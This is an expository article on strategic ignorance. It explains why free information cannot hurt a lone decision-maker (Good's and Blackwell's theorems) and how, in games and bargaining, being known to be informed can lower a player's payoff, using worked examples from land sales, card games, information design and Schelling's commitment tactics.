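# Strategic Ignorance: When Refusing Free Information Is Causally Justified

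## Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

Strategic ignorance is refusing information because other people will act differently if they believe one has it. Economists and game theorists study it mostly in bargaining and partnerships. It is puzzling because one of the most secure results in decision theory seems to rule it out. Free information, which takes no money, time or effort to obtain, cannot lower the expected payoff of a person who decides alone and uses it well, but it can when a second person is involved.

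Suppose a woman wants to buy a plot of land. The soil is equally likely to be clean or polluted, and the seller knows no more than she does. He will make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, choosing between two contracts. The first includes a warranty against pollution. It is worth 40 (in thousands of dollars) to her whether or not the soil is polluted, and 40 to him on average. The second has a higher price and no warranty. It is worth 90 to him in either case, but to her it is worth 10 if the soil is clean and −50 if it is polluted. If they make no deal, both get nothing.

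If she knows nothing about the soil, the contract without a warranty is worth −20 to her on average, so she would reject it. The seller can work this out, so he offers the warranty, and she gets 40. Now suppose she receives a free survey that settles the question, and the seller knows she has read it. She will sign the contract without a warranty whenever the soil is clean, which gives him 90 half the time. His average of 45 is better than the 40 he gets with the warranty, so he offers the contract without one. She gets 10 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 5. Although the survey was accurate and she used it sensibly, she ends up with 35 less than she would have had without it. She would have done better to leave the survey sealed where the seller could see it.

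### The terms

Decision theorists describe a choice by its states, acts and payoffs. A state is a way the world might be that the chooser cannot control, such as clean or polluted soil. Each act has a payoff in each state, a number for how much the chooser values the result. Her prior probabilities are how likely she thinks each state is before she learns more. A signal is anything she might observe that bears on the state, such as a survey, a forecast or a tip. She gets her posterior probabilities by conditioning on the signal, which means dropping every possibility it rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add to one. The expected payoff of an act is its payoff in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state and added up. The value of information is the expected payoff with the information minus the expected payoff without it.

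Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A strategy is a player's full plan for every situation that might come up, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only his or her own. When the land buyer hasn't seen the survey, in one equilibrium the seller offers the warranty and the buyer accepts only that contract. He would get nothing if he switched to the harsh contract, and she would get nothing if she turned down the warranty. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The calculation above assumed that the payoffs, the odds and the buyer's ignorance were common knowledge between the two of them.

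### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. He showed that when someone decides alone, observing a free signal before choosing gives her an expected payoff at least as high as choosing at once.

The proof needs only a little notation. Write p(k) for the probability of getting signal k, E(a) for the expected payoff of act a on the prior probabilities, and E(a | k) for its expected payoff after signal k. For any fixed act, averaging over the signals gives back the prior figure:

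Σₖ p(k) E(a | k) = E(a)

Let a* be the best act without information. After any signal, a* is still on the menu, so the best act at that point does at least as well as a*:

maxₐ E(a | k) ≥ E(a* | k)

Multiply both sides by p(k) and add over all the signals:

Σₖ p(k) maxₐ E(a | k) ≥ Σₖ p(k) E(a* | k) = E(a*) = maxₐ E(a)

The left side is the average payoff from choosing the best act after seeing the signal, and the right side is the highest average payoff from an act chosen without seeing it. The two are equal only if some single act is best whichever signal comes. Otherwise, looking strictly raises the chooser's average payoff.

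In *Don't Look Now*, Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow illustrate this step with an analogy. A government wants to maximise total net income and must choose from a fixed menu of tax regimes. It can apply one regime to the whole United States or give each state the regime that is best for that state. Every resident lives in exactly one state, and each state does at least as well under its own best regime as under the national one, so the total must be at least as high under the tailored scheme. The U.S. states correspond to the possible signals, and the tailored scheme corresponds to the policy of looking first.

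Good wrote his note to answer a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined a bettor who calculates one probability that a horse will win from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, and another from everything the bettor knows, including that fact. Both calculations are correct given their evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should act on the second. Good answered that consulting the rest of what one knows is itself a free observation, so the theorem covers it.

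Others reached this result before Good, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The earliest known proof is in a manuscript that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey left when he died in January 1930, published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, argued in 1931 that over a series of bets, a bettor's total expected gain is at least as large with more information as with less. L. J. Savage independently proved a version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the value of sample information for statisticians in 1961, and Good acknowledged their influence.

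### An investment, with and without a signal

Suppose an investment pays +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise, and staying out pays 0. Without information, it is best to invest, with an expected payoff of 60 − 40 = 20.

The investor now gets a free signal that is right 80% of the time in either state. The signal is "good" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The chance of success is then 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, and investing is worth about 71.4. The signal is "bad" with probability 0.44. The chance of success is then about 0.27, and she stays out because investing would be worth about −45. Her expected payoff with the signal is 0.56 × 71.4, or 40, compared with 20 without it. A perfect signal would let her invest only when the investment succeeds, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 = 60. The value of information is therefore 20 for the 80% signal and 40 for the perfect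 one.

| Information | What the investor does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Invests | 20 |
| 80%-accurate signal | Invests only on "good" | 40 |
| Perfect signal | Invests only on "good" | 60 |

The theorem holds on average, but the signal can do harm in a particular case. In 12% of cases, it reads "bad" although the investment would have succeeded, and the investor misses a gain of 100 that she would have made without looking. In 32% of cases, it correctly saves her from losing 100. The signal's value is the 20-point difference in probability times 100, or 20.

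A weak signal can be worth nothing. If this one were right only 55% of the time, success would still be slightly more likely than failure after a "bad" reading, so she would invest regardless and her expected payoff would stay at 20. The signal has value only above 60% accuracy, where a bad reading would change her mind. She doesn't have to trust the source, either. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a bettor hears a free tip on a horse, and the calculation requires only that the bettor have some opinion about how often the tipster is right. A tipster who is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one who is right 80% of the time, provided the bettor knows it.

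Ramsey proved the same result with a graph. He plotted the best achievable expected payoff against the probability of the state in question, and showed that under his assumptions the curve always bends upwards. In the investment case the curve is flat at 0 until the probability of success reaches 0.5, then climbs in a straight line to 100. The 80% signal splits the prior of 0.6 into two posteriors, 0.86 and 0.27, whose weighted average is 0.6. At 0.6, the straight line joining the points on the curve for those two posteriors has a height of 40, while the curve has a height of 20. The difference is the value of seeing the signal. Ramsey had already allowed for imperfect signals. He considered learning a fact that only shifts the probability of the state in question, and found a positive gain unless that fact is irrelevant.

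### Ranking sources of information

Good compared looking with not looking. The statistician David Blackwell had already compared one source of information with another in papers of 1951 and 1953. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone who has A's readings could produce B's by adding random noise, without observing the world again. For example, flipping a perfect reading one time in five produces the 80% signal. Blackwell proved that A is at least as good as B for every decision-maker, whatever her payoffs and prior, exactly when B is a garbling of A. Not looking is equivalent to using a source whose reading is always the same. Such a source is a garbling of any other, so Good's theorem is a special case of Blackwell's.

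Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, explains the advantage of better information in terms of plans. With a perfect weather forecast, a person can follow the plan of carrying an umbrella exactly when it rains. No rule for reacting to a forecast that is right 70% of the time achieves this. The better source allows every plan that the worse one does, and usually more.

Most pairs of sources cannot be ranked. For example, one alarm might always sound before a bad investment but also sound before half of the good ones, while another never sounds before a good investment but misses half of the bad ones. In the example above, the first alarm gives an expected payoff of 30 and the second gives 40. If the loss on a failed investment rises from 100 to 400, the first alarm still gives 30 but the second gives 0, because investing when it is silent now loses money on average. Neither alarm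 is a garbling of the other, and which one is better depends on the payoffs.

### What the proof takes for granted

Good's algebra is not in dispute. Anyone who thinks that a rational person may refuse free information has to reject a premise, and there are four to choose from:

1. Learning changes neither the chooser's options nor anyone else's behaviour.
2. The act of looking is no evidence about the states.
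3. The chooser updates by conditioning and then chooses well, and she is sure of this in advance.
4. Knowing is neither pleasant nor painful in itself.

Each kind of justified or half-justified refusal drops one of them.

The first assumption is that knowing something does not itself change a person's payoffs, so the proof compares the same payoffs with and without the signal. This assumption fails for a person who declines a medical test because she would rather not live with the result. Her choice may be sensible, because for her the payoff of each outcome depends on whether she knows about it. One can call this a cost and say that the information was never free, but then the theorem does not apply to her case.

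The proof assumes that looking is not itself evidence about the states, an assumption that is easy to overlook because it usually holds. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) discusses a case, adapted from Patrick Maher, in which it fails. A psychologist, Professor Finkelstein, puts one coin in a black box and another in a white box, then invites a subject to bet that the black-box coin lies heads up. The subject may look in the white box first. Finkelstein has tried to predict, with 60% reliability, whether the subject will look, and if he expected a look, he left the black-box coin heads up. Looking in the white box does not affect the black-box coin, but a subject who decides to look should still raise the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6 before seeing anything. Some people refuse to look because looking would itself be bad news. Whether that is ever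 reasonable depends on whether an act's expected payoff should count what the act merely indicates or only what it causes.

Good's argument assumes that the chooser expects to update correctly and then pick the best act. Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives two deliberately silly examples of choosers who don't meet this condition. In one, a prisoner firmly believes that his captor is about to insert a worm into his brain, which will make him update on the opposite of whatever the experiment reveals. In the other, a compulsive loser updates correctly and then picks the worst act. Neither should want the information. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, stresses that the assumption concerns what the chooser expects of herself, so even someone who will in fact update flawlessly can have reason to refuse if she isn't certain of it. Neth also notes, as Good himself did in 1974,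 that the argument does not carry over to deciding whether somebody else should learn more before choosing.

Two further cases challenge the same premise. The first is a clock, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson devised and Ahmed and Salow used against Good. In Ye's small version, the face has no marks and one hand, which points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. A glance rules out only the position opposite the true one. If the hand is at 1, the viewer is left with 4, 1 and 2, so she thinks it two-thirds likely that the number is even, and she is wrong. The same happens at every position. Suppose she is offered bets on odd and on even that each win 40 cents or lose 60. Without a glance she declines both, but after one she takes the losing bet every time. She cannot tell which three positions her glance has left open, since if she could, she would know that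 the hand was at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow concede that it is controversial whether evidence can work like this. Good's proof depends on evidence not working this way, because it sorts the possibilities into signals that never overlap.

The second case arises because some theories of rational choice allow extra caution about risk, whereas Good's chooser maximises expected payoff. Ye works through one such theory, in which a chooser with an even chance of improving on a guaranteed minimum gives that improvement a weight of only a quarter. Such a person can prefer a safer lottery now while knowing that free news might lead her to switch to a riskier one. Judging by her present preferences, she should refuse the news. Some philosophers and economists take this as evidence against the theory, while others take it as evidence against the idea that free information is always worth having.

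The remaining premise concerns options and other people's behaviour. Skyrms illustrates the part about options with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for a crucial moment. When Abbott keeps asking whether it is dry, Costello is sure that it is, because he lit it earlier to check. The test gave him accurate information but used up the match. In the land sale, the survey left the soil unchanged but removed the seller's reason to offer a warranty. He could change his offer only because he knew that the buyer had read the survey.

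## How knowing more can lower a player's payoff

In the land sale, the buyer lost 35 because the seller knew that she had read the survey. A simpler card game that Auster and Dana describe produces the same kind of loss. A dealer shuffles an ordinary deck and lays one card face down. Ann names a colour, red or black, and Ben hears her answer before naming his own. If both are right, each gets 1. If both are wrong, neither gets anything. If only one is right, that player gets 50 and the other gets nothing.

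When neither player has seen the card, Ben learns nothing from Ann's answer. He has an even chance of getting 1 if he agrees with her and an even chance of getting 50 if he contradicts her, so his expected payoffs are 0.5 and 25. He therefore contradicts her, exactly one of them is right, and each has an expected payoff of 25.

Now suppose Ann looks at the card first while Ben watches her do it. A wrong answer gives her nothing whatever Ben does, and a right one gives her at least 1, so she names the true colour. Ben can work this out, so he learns the colour from her answer and repeats it, and each gets 1. Ann's look at the card has lowered both players' payoffs by 24.

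The result changes again if Ann looks while Ben believes she hasn't. She names the true colour, he contradicts her as before, and she gets 50.

Writers disagree about where the game comes from. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, credit a game of the same form to Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir. In that version, two right answers pay 2 each and a lone right answer pays 6, so the players expect 3 each when neither has seen the card and get 2 each when both have. Game theorists also cite *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990) for the general point that a player may want to give up useful information. In it, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir study an outsider, the "maven", who knows something that matters to the players but does not play. They ask which outcomes the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by passing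 information to the players. If a maven announces the colour in the card game, the only equilibrium gives the players 1 each.

### Direct and strategic effects

Ann's expected payoff depends on whether she has looked and on how Ben responds to her answer:

| | Ben contradicts her | Ben agrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has not looked | 25 | 0.5 |
| Ann has looked | 50 | 1 |

If Ben goes on contradicting Ann, looking raises her payoff from 25 to 50. This gain of 25 is the direct effect, which is the effect of information when everyone else behaves as before. Good's theorem covers this case because a rival whose behaviour does not change is like any other part of the world Ann cannot control, so the direct effect is never negative for a player who uses the information well. The strategic effect is the gain or loss that comes from others changing their behaviour because she is informed.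 When Ben switches from contradicting to agreeing, her payoff drops from 50 to 1, a loss of 49 that outweighs the gain of 25 and leaves her 24 worse off overall.

The size of each part depends on which of Ben's responses we hold fixed. If he agrees with her throughout, looking raises her payoff by only 0.5, and the switch in his behaviour lowers it by 24.5. The total is the same and the direct effect is still positive. In the land sale the direct effect was zero, because a buyer who gets the warranty offer takes it whatever the survey result, so the whole loss of 35 was strategic.

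Ponssard's *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* (1976) gave an early explanation of why knowing more can lower a player's payoff. Competitors are part of the environment, and they may change because someone has run an experiment on another part of it. An analyst then can't assume that the states of the world are independent of the decision-maker's own acts, an assumption made in the theory for a lone decision-maker.

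Ben does not switch as soon as he suspects something. Let q be the probability he gives to Ann's having looked. If he agrees with her, he gets 1 when she has looked and 0.5 on average when she hasn't. If he contradicts her, he gets nothing when she has looked and 25 on average when she hasn't. He should agree only if

q + 0.5(1 − q) > 25(1 − q)

This holds when q is above 49/51, or about 96%. At 95% he still does better by contradicting her, which gives him an expected payoff of 1.25, against 0.975 for agreeing. The threshold is high because the prize for being right alone is so large. If the payoffs were 2 and 6, the threshold would fall to 50%.

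Ann can know the card's colour and still do well if Ben has even a little doubt about whether she knows it. Suppose the dealer shows her the card nine times out of ten, and Ben knows the odds but never finds out which times. He contradicts her every time, so she averages 47.5, nearly twice what she gets if she never sees the card, and he averages 2.5.

### Private content and secret possession

People often call information private when others don't have it. Ann's information was private in that sense, but this did not protect her, because Ben knew she had looked at the card even though he never saw it. Hiding that one has information is harder than hiding its content, because others must not even suspect that one has learned anything. Learning is overt when the other players know it has happened, and covert when they do not. Ann loses 24 by learning overtly and gains 25 by learning covertly,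 though she sees the same card.

Even when the content of a player's information is private, her actions can reveal it, as Ann's answer revealed the colour. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002) cite a similar result by Gal-Or that, in a market where one firm moves first and another responds, the leader can be worse off for having information that the follower can infer. No leak was needed in the land sale, because the seller changed his offer without knowing what the survey had found.

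Einy and colleagues also separate two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the better-informed of two players earns more than the other in a given game. The second is whether a given player would earn more if she knew more, which means comparing two different games. Ann's loss of 24 comes from the second comparison. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, make the first comparison in global games, where players have imperfect information about the economic conditions that determine their payoffs. They find cases in which the better-informed player earns less than her rival in the only equilibrium. She faces little or no uncertainty about the conditions but may face more about what her rival will do.

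### Why ignorance has to be visible

If looking at the card while Ben watches lowers Ann's payoff by 24, she would rather not look. But suppose she is alone with the card before Ben comes in, and he can't tell whether she turned it over.

If Ben believes that she didn't look, he will contradict her, and looking raises her payoff from 25 to 50. If he believes that she looked, he will agree with her, and looking raises her payoff from 0.5 to 1. Looking doubles her payoff in both cases, and also when Ben sometimes agrees and sometimes contradicts, because without it she is right half the time and a wrong answer earns her nothing. Looking is therefore her better choice whatever he does. Ben can work this out, so in the only equilibrium she looks, he repeats her answer, and both get 1.

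Unobservable ignorance unravels in this way even though both players would prefer it to last. Ann could promise not to look, but she would make the same promise if she had looked, so Ben learns nothing from it. If she keeps her word, Ben agrees with her anyway, and her expected payoff is 0.5, the lowest of all. Experimenters have tested this prediction by hiding subjects' refusals from their partners.

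Ann can avoid the lower payoff by letting Ben check that she is ignorant. She can ask him to hold the card, or name her colour before the dealer draws one. Either is a commitment, a visible and hard-to-reverse restriction on one's own later choices that changes what others do. Thomas Schelling made such commitments central to his account of bargaining.

An imperfect check can be enough. Suppose a camera catches a peek with probability d and shows Ben nothing otherwise, and Ben contradicts her unless he sees her caught. If she peeks, she expects 1 × d + 50 × (1 − d). If she doesn't, she gets 25. Peeking stops being worthwhile once d reaches 25/49, or about 51%. A camera that misses nearly half of all peeks is therefore enough to deter her, and Ben, knowing this, is right to contradict her.

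### When more information is safe

In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) objected that game theorists had concluded that information can hurt by comparing the equilibria of two different games. In the card game, nobody has looked in the first game, while in the second Ann has looked and Ben knows it. Ann knows more in the second game, but so does Ben. Neyman argued that one should embed both situations in a single larger game whose players lack complete information, and then improve one player's information while leaving everyone else's unchanged. He proved that the player who alone learns more cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

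The card game shows why. If chance decides whether Ann sees the card, and Ben knows the odds but not the outcome, he must respond to her answer in the same way whether or not she saw it. Only the direct effect of seeing the card then remains. If he contradicts her, she gets 50 when she has seen the card and 25 when she hasn't. If the odds that she sees it are above 96% and he agrees with her, she gets 1 rather than 0.5.

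This does not dissolve the puzzle for Ann if she has to decide in front of Ben whether to turn the card over. She is then choosing between two games, so she needs the comparison that Neyman rejects. His theorem shows that her loss comes from Ben's knowing she has seen the card, not from her knowing its colour. The two results are compatible as advice, since a player can safely learn something if nobody will know she has learned it, but should think carefully before learning it if others will know.

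Neyman's guarantee helps Ann only if Ben's beliefs stay the same, and he may suspect her without seeing anything. When she was alone with the card, he knew she could look, so he assumed she had. That assumption hurt her whether she looked or not, which left looking as her only sensible choice. To avoid the harm, she needed to keep Ben from knowing that she had the opportunity to look.

In some games, even overt learning does no harm. In *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999) study games with a unique Pareto payoff profile, meaning that, given what the players know, one combination of payoffs is the best available for every player at once. They proved that the players can reach that combination in equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. Two colleagues trying to meet at the right café are playing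 such a game. So is anyone playing alone, since a single player's highest payoff is the best for everybody, and so Blackwell's comparison of information sources is a special case.

The card game fails the test because no outcome is best for both players when they know the colour. If both are right, each gets 1, but if only one is right, that player gets 50 and the other gets 0. If being the only one right paid 0.5 instead of 50, both being right would be best for both players, and showing them the card could only help.

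The 2003 journal version, *Positive value of information in games*, adds a partial converse. For any range of possible payoffs in which no combination is best for everyone, there is a game with exactly that range in which a player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Information can still help in other such games. If a lone right answer pays 1.5, the players no longer have a common best outcome, yet they expect only 0.75 each without seeing the card and get 1 each after seeing it. Whether information hurts a player in a particular game depends on how the players' moves lead to payoffs, as well as on which payoffs are possible.

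Zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses, are the opposite extreme from shared interests. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel confirm, for a very broad class of these games, that more information cannot hurt the player who gets it. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff, even against an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best response to it. A player who learns more can still use her old strategy, so her guarantee cannot fall, and in these games the equilibrium payoff equals the guarantee. Ann's 25 was not guaranteed in this way, because it depended on Ben finding it worthwhile to contradict her. Their game was not zero-sum, since together they made 50 when they disagreed and at most 2 when they agreed.

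Pęski had already worked out the full ranking for zero-sum games with finitely many signals and moves. When the players' sources have unrelated errors, a change in their information leaves a player at least as well off in every such game exactly when, in Blackwell's sense, her new source is at least as good as her old one and her opponent's new source is no better than his old one.

Outside these classes, there are few general rules. Borm (1988) studied two-person conflicts in which one side learns something about a chance event, and found that the informed and the uninformed player can rank the different kinds of information in any way the definitions do not rule out. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that, unless one restricts which features of the game may change, almost every game can have a negative marginal value of information, meaning that some small change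 that adds information lowers a player's payoff. The proof establishes that a harmful change exists, but it gives no reason to think that the information people actually receive is usually harmful.

### A tip that everybody believes

In the card game, one player's learning tips off the other. Information can also do harm when both players receive the same honest news and interpret it correctly. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives an example with two investors who must each put money into firm A or firm B. Only one firm will succeed, and each is equally likely to. Investing in the successful firm brings a profit of 1, which the investors split if they both chose it. They choose at the same time and cannot agree to back different firms, and Milchtaich looks at the equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy.

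With no information, each investor chooses at random. Three times in four at least one of them has backed the right firm, so together they expect 0.75. Now an outsider publicly names one firm, and both know how often his tips are right:

| Accuracy of the tip | What each investor does | Expected joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | Picks at random | 0.75 |
| 60% | Backs the named firm 80% of the time | 0.72 |
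| 67% | Always backs the named firm | 0.67 |
| 75% | Always backs the named firm | 0.75 |
| 100% | Always backs the named firm | 1 |

When they know little, the two investors may back different firms by chance. A moderately good tip draws both to the same firm, so if the tip is wrong, neither has backed the better one. The tip helps them only if it is right more than 75% of the time.

For a lone decision-maker, Ramsey's curve always bends upwards. The investors' joint profit instead has a local peak of 0.75 at even odds, falls on either side of it, and rises again towards certainty. Milchtaich examines how a seller of information can exploit these dips. If the seller offers the truth straight away, the investors will pay up to 0.25 for it, since it raises their joint profit from 0.75 to 1. But suppose he first publishes a free tip that is right two times in three. He could find out which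 firm will succeed and roll a die, naming that firm on four of the six faces and the other firm on the remaining two. The investors now expect only 0.67, so they will pay 0.33 for the truth. He earns about 0.08 more than if he had sold them the truth straight away, and they end up about 0.08 worse off.

Milchtaich proves that a free signal of this kind lowers the buyer's payoff by at least as much as it raises the seller's. By Good's theorem, free information cannot lower the expected payoff of someone who faces an ordinary decision alone, so the seller cannot gain this way from such a buyer.

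He assumes that the buyer cannot refuse the free signal. In another of his examples, refusal is clearly impossible. A judge thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty and convicts whenever the probability is at least 50%, so the prosecutor is certain to win. An outsider then investigates and reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for just under a quarter of the guilty ones. After an "innocent" report, the judge thinks guilt is slightly less likely than not and acquits. The prosecutor's chance of winning falls from 100% to about 60%. Ignoring the report would not help the prosecutor, because the outsider can take it straight to the judge.

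An investor gains nothing by being the only one to refuse the tip. Suppose one of them visibly ignores a tip that is right two times in three and picks a firm at random, while the other follows it. The one who refused expects a third, the same as if both had followed the tip, and the other expects a half. If both refused, each would expect 0.375, but each could then do better by reading the tip, so they would need an agreement that both could enforce.

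### Letting players choose whether to look

Information design is a branch of economics that studies how someone who controls information, called the designer, should release it to influence what others do. The usual theory assumes that people read what the designer sends them. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2022) adds a stage to the game at which they may refuse to.

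In Taneva and Wiseman's model, the designer first fixes a rule for what message each player will receive in each state of the world. The players then choose, simultaneously and publicly, whether to look at their messages. Once everyone has seen who looked, they choose their actions. A player who ignores a message cannot look at it later, and also gives up the chance to use it to coordinate with the others. Taneva and Wiseman point out that ignoring a message can help a player only if the choice is public. A hidden choice could not affect what the other players do, so looking would always be at least as good as ignoring, as it was for Ann when she was alone with the card.

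They illustrate the model with a government agency that wants to buy an internet connection. Two technical solutions are equally likely to be the right one, and the agency lacks the expertise to tell which is. It can publish a report on its operations that would let the bidders work this out. A small company could invest in the right solution before bidding, which would let it bid low. A large company, with many other clients, won't invest but can bid high or low. If both read the report, the small company invests in the right solution, because that gives it the highest payoff whatever its rival bids. The large company responds with a low bid, each company gets a payoff of 1, and the agency gets what it wanted.

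Now suppose the small company submits its bid before the report comes out. It doesn't know which solution to invest in, and guessing is worse on average than not investing, so it doesn't invest and bids high. The large company sees that it can bid high too, and each company gets 2.

As in Ann's case, the change in payoff splits into a direct effect and a strategic effect. If the large company kept bidding high, reading the report would raise the small company's payoff from 2 to 3, a direct effect of +1. But the large company switches to a low bid, which lowers that payoff from 3 to 1, a strategic effect of −2. The agency loses out when the small company refuses to read the report, since its report was accurate but it gets two high bids and no suitable investment.

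A designer therefore has to satisfy what Taneva and Wiseman call Look constraints, under which each player must expect to do at least as well by reading as by publicly refusing to. They compare these with the participation constraints of contract theory, which require that people be willing to take part in a scheme. The designer can meet a Look constraint by raising the payoff from reading or lowering the payoff from refusing. These two methods interfere with each other, because changing what one player learns also changes how that player will react when somebody else refuses.

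The constraint can matter even in games where nobody would refuse the plain truth. Two firms each pick one of two projects, only one of which can succeed. A firm that picks the right one alone earns 1, and if both pick it, each earns 1.5. The designer wants both to pick the wrong one. If the firms had to read the messages, the designer's best plan would be to recommend a project publicly and make it the wrong one 60% of the time. It sounds absurd to follow such advice, but each firm wants the other's company. Following the tip along with the other firm gives a 40% chance of 1.5, and doing the opposite alone gives a 60% chance of 1. Both are worth 0.6, so a firm that expects the other to follow is just willing to do so. (Both would be better off if they jointly did the opposite. Taneva and Wiseman assume throughout that the players settle on whichever equilibrium suits the designer.)

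If one firm publicly ignores the tip, it will pick at random. Following the tip no longer helps the other firm match its choice, so the other firm does the opposite of what the tip recommends and is right 60% of the time. The first firm refuses the tip because its expected payoff is 0.65 if it refuses and 0.6 if it reads. The designer can make both firms willing to read the tip again by making it wrong only 57% of the time. In a 2023 revision by Taneva and Wiseman, the designer may do better by giving the two firms different information, even though the firms are identical.

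The effect is more drastic when speculators are deciding whether to attack a currency that is equally likely to be weak or strong. An attack on a weak currency always succeeds and pays each attacker 2. An attack on a strong one pays each attacker 1 if at least two take part, but a lone attacker loses 1. If everyone had to listen, a designer who wants to protect the currency could publicly advise against attacking whenever it is strong and half the time when it is weak. After that advice, the speculators would think it two-thirds likely that the currency is strong, just enough to make attacking alone not worthwhile. The designer would prevent a successful attack three times in four, and each speculator's expected payoff would be 0.5.

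Then one speculator publicly refuses to listen to the designer's messages. Knowing nothing, she will attack, since even a lone attack is worth 0.5 on average. The others see this, so they know they would not be attacking alone even if the currency is strong, and they attack too. Each speculator's expected payoff is 1.5, and the messages no longer have any influence. Her refusal works because it makes her behaviour predictable, so the others can safely follow.

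In a variant where attacking a weak currency pays each speculator only 1 if everybody attacks, the designer can recover some of the loss by telling the speculators the exact truth. They then attack only when the currency is weak. This designer has to reveal more, whereas the designer of the misleading project tip had to make the tip less informative.

In the standard theory, being able to send further messages that depend on what players have done never hurts a designer. Once players can refuse information, the designer can do worse by waiting until Ann has declined to look before telling Ben how to punish her, because Ben must then be willing to open that message too. Letting the players talk to each other can help the designer for a related reason. Suppose Ben will punish Ann's refusal only if he doesn't know the state, but the designer's plan requires him to know it. The designer can give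 Ben's information to Ann and have her pass it on. Ann then looks, because if she refused, Ben would stay uninformed and punish her.

It would be natural to suppose that a right to refuse information at least benefits the people who hold it. In the bidding, project and currency examples it does. Taneva and Wiseman construct a game with two players and two equally likely states in which it harms both. These are the payoffs to one player when the designer offers to reveal the state completely:

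| | The other looks | The other ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Looks | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| Ignores | 1.12 | 0.15 |

A player who ignores the state takes an action that is good for her only if the other player matches it, and an informed opponent does better by matching. Her refusal to learn the state then raises her payoff by 0.01 and lowers his from 1.11 to 0.14. She also gains 0.01 by refusing if he has refused. Both players therefore ignore the state and get 0.15 each, although they would get 1.11 each if neither could refuse. A designer who wants the players to do well has to offer them partial information about the state, and even then they get less than if they had been forced to learn it fully.

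## Staying uninformed as a commitment in bargaining

Ann did well in the card game only when Ben could check that she hadn't seen the card. The American economist Thomas Schelling had worked out in the 1950s why a bargainer might want to be visibly ignorant. As Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the underlying idea came to him in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea in practice, and he began writing it down after moving to Yale in 1953.

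*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates commitment with a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he would refuse it, and the seller can see this. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the house sells for $16,000.

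A seller could just as well bind herself to $19,000. To study the race to commit first, Schelling imagines a society in which saying "cross my heart" binds a speaker absolutely, so whoever makes the first final offer wins. He then has the two sides bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer once signed, but the other side learns of it only on delivery. Two letters can therefore cross in the post, leaving the bargainers with incompatible final offers and no sale.

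Suppose the seller can't receive letters, and the buyer knows it. The buyer can still sign a final offer, but it won't reach the seller in time to stop her from signing one too. If both sign, they are deadlocked. Only the buyer can prevent this, by not signing, so he has a reason to give way.

### Parachutists, pedestrians and policemen

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) made the general claim that genuine ignorance can help a player whose opponent recognises it and takes it into account, though never in a zero-sum game.

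Schelling tried out one case on an informal sample of people. Two parachutists land in unfamiliar country with identical maps and must find each other before they can be rescued. They can't communicate, and neither likes walking. Only one of them knows where the other landed, and both are aware of this. Most people who played the uninformed parachutist stayed where they were, and nearly everyone who played the informed one accepted having to walk the whole way. He thought it would be even better to have a radio that could send but not receive, because its owner could announce that she was staying put and her partner couldn't argue.

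He saw the same tactic in a couple arguing by telephone about where to have dinner. The wife wins by naming a restaurant and hanging up. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, give a similar example from a crowded street. When two people are about to walk into each other and only one has noticed, that one steps aside and the other keeps to her path. They add that a person who expects such encounters could deliberately keep her eyes on the ground, and others would still have to step around her, even if they suspected what she was doing.

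Ignorance can also protect people from threats. A racketeer can't sell protection to a shopkeeper he never finds at home. Schelling suggested that a law confining a kidnap victim's friends and relatives would make kidnapping less profitable, since the kidnapper would have nobody to send his demand to. He admitted that such a law was perhaps impractical. A firm that hands the debts it is owed to a collection agency gets some of the same protection, because its debtors can no longer reach it with pleas or threats.

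In another of Schelling's examples, a policeman is directing traffic at a junction. If a driver looks at his signal and then ignores it, he has to stop what he is doing and write a ticket, or other drivers will stop obeying him. If she visibly hasn't looked, she seems merely stupid and he has little reason to ticket her, so she takes a right of way that wasn't hers. He noticed that children use the same trick when they avoid a parent's warning glance.

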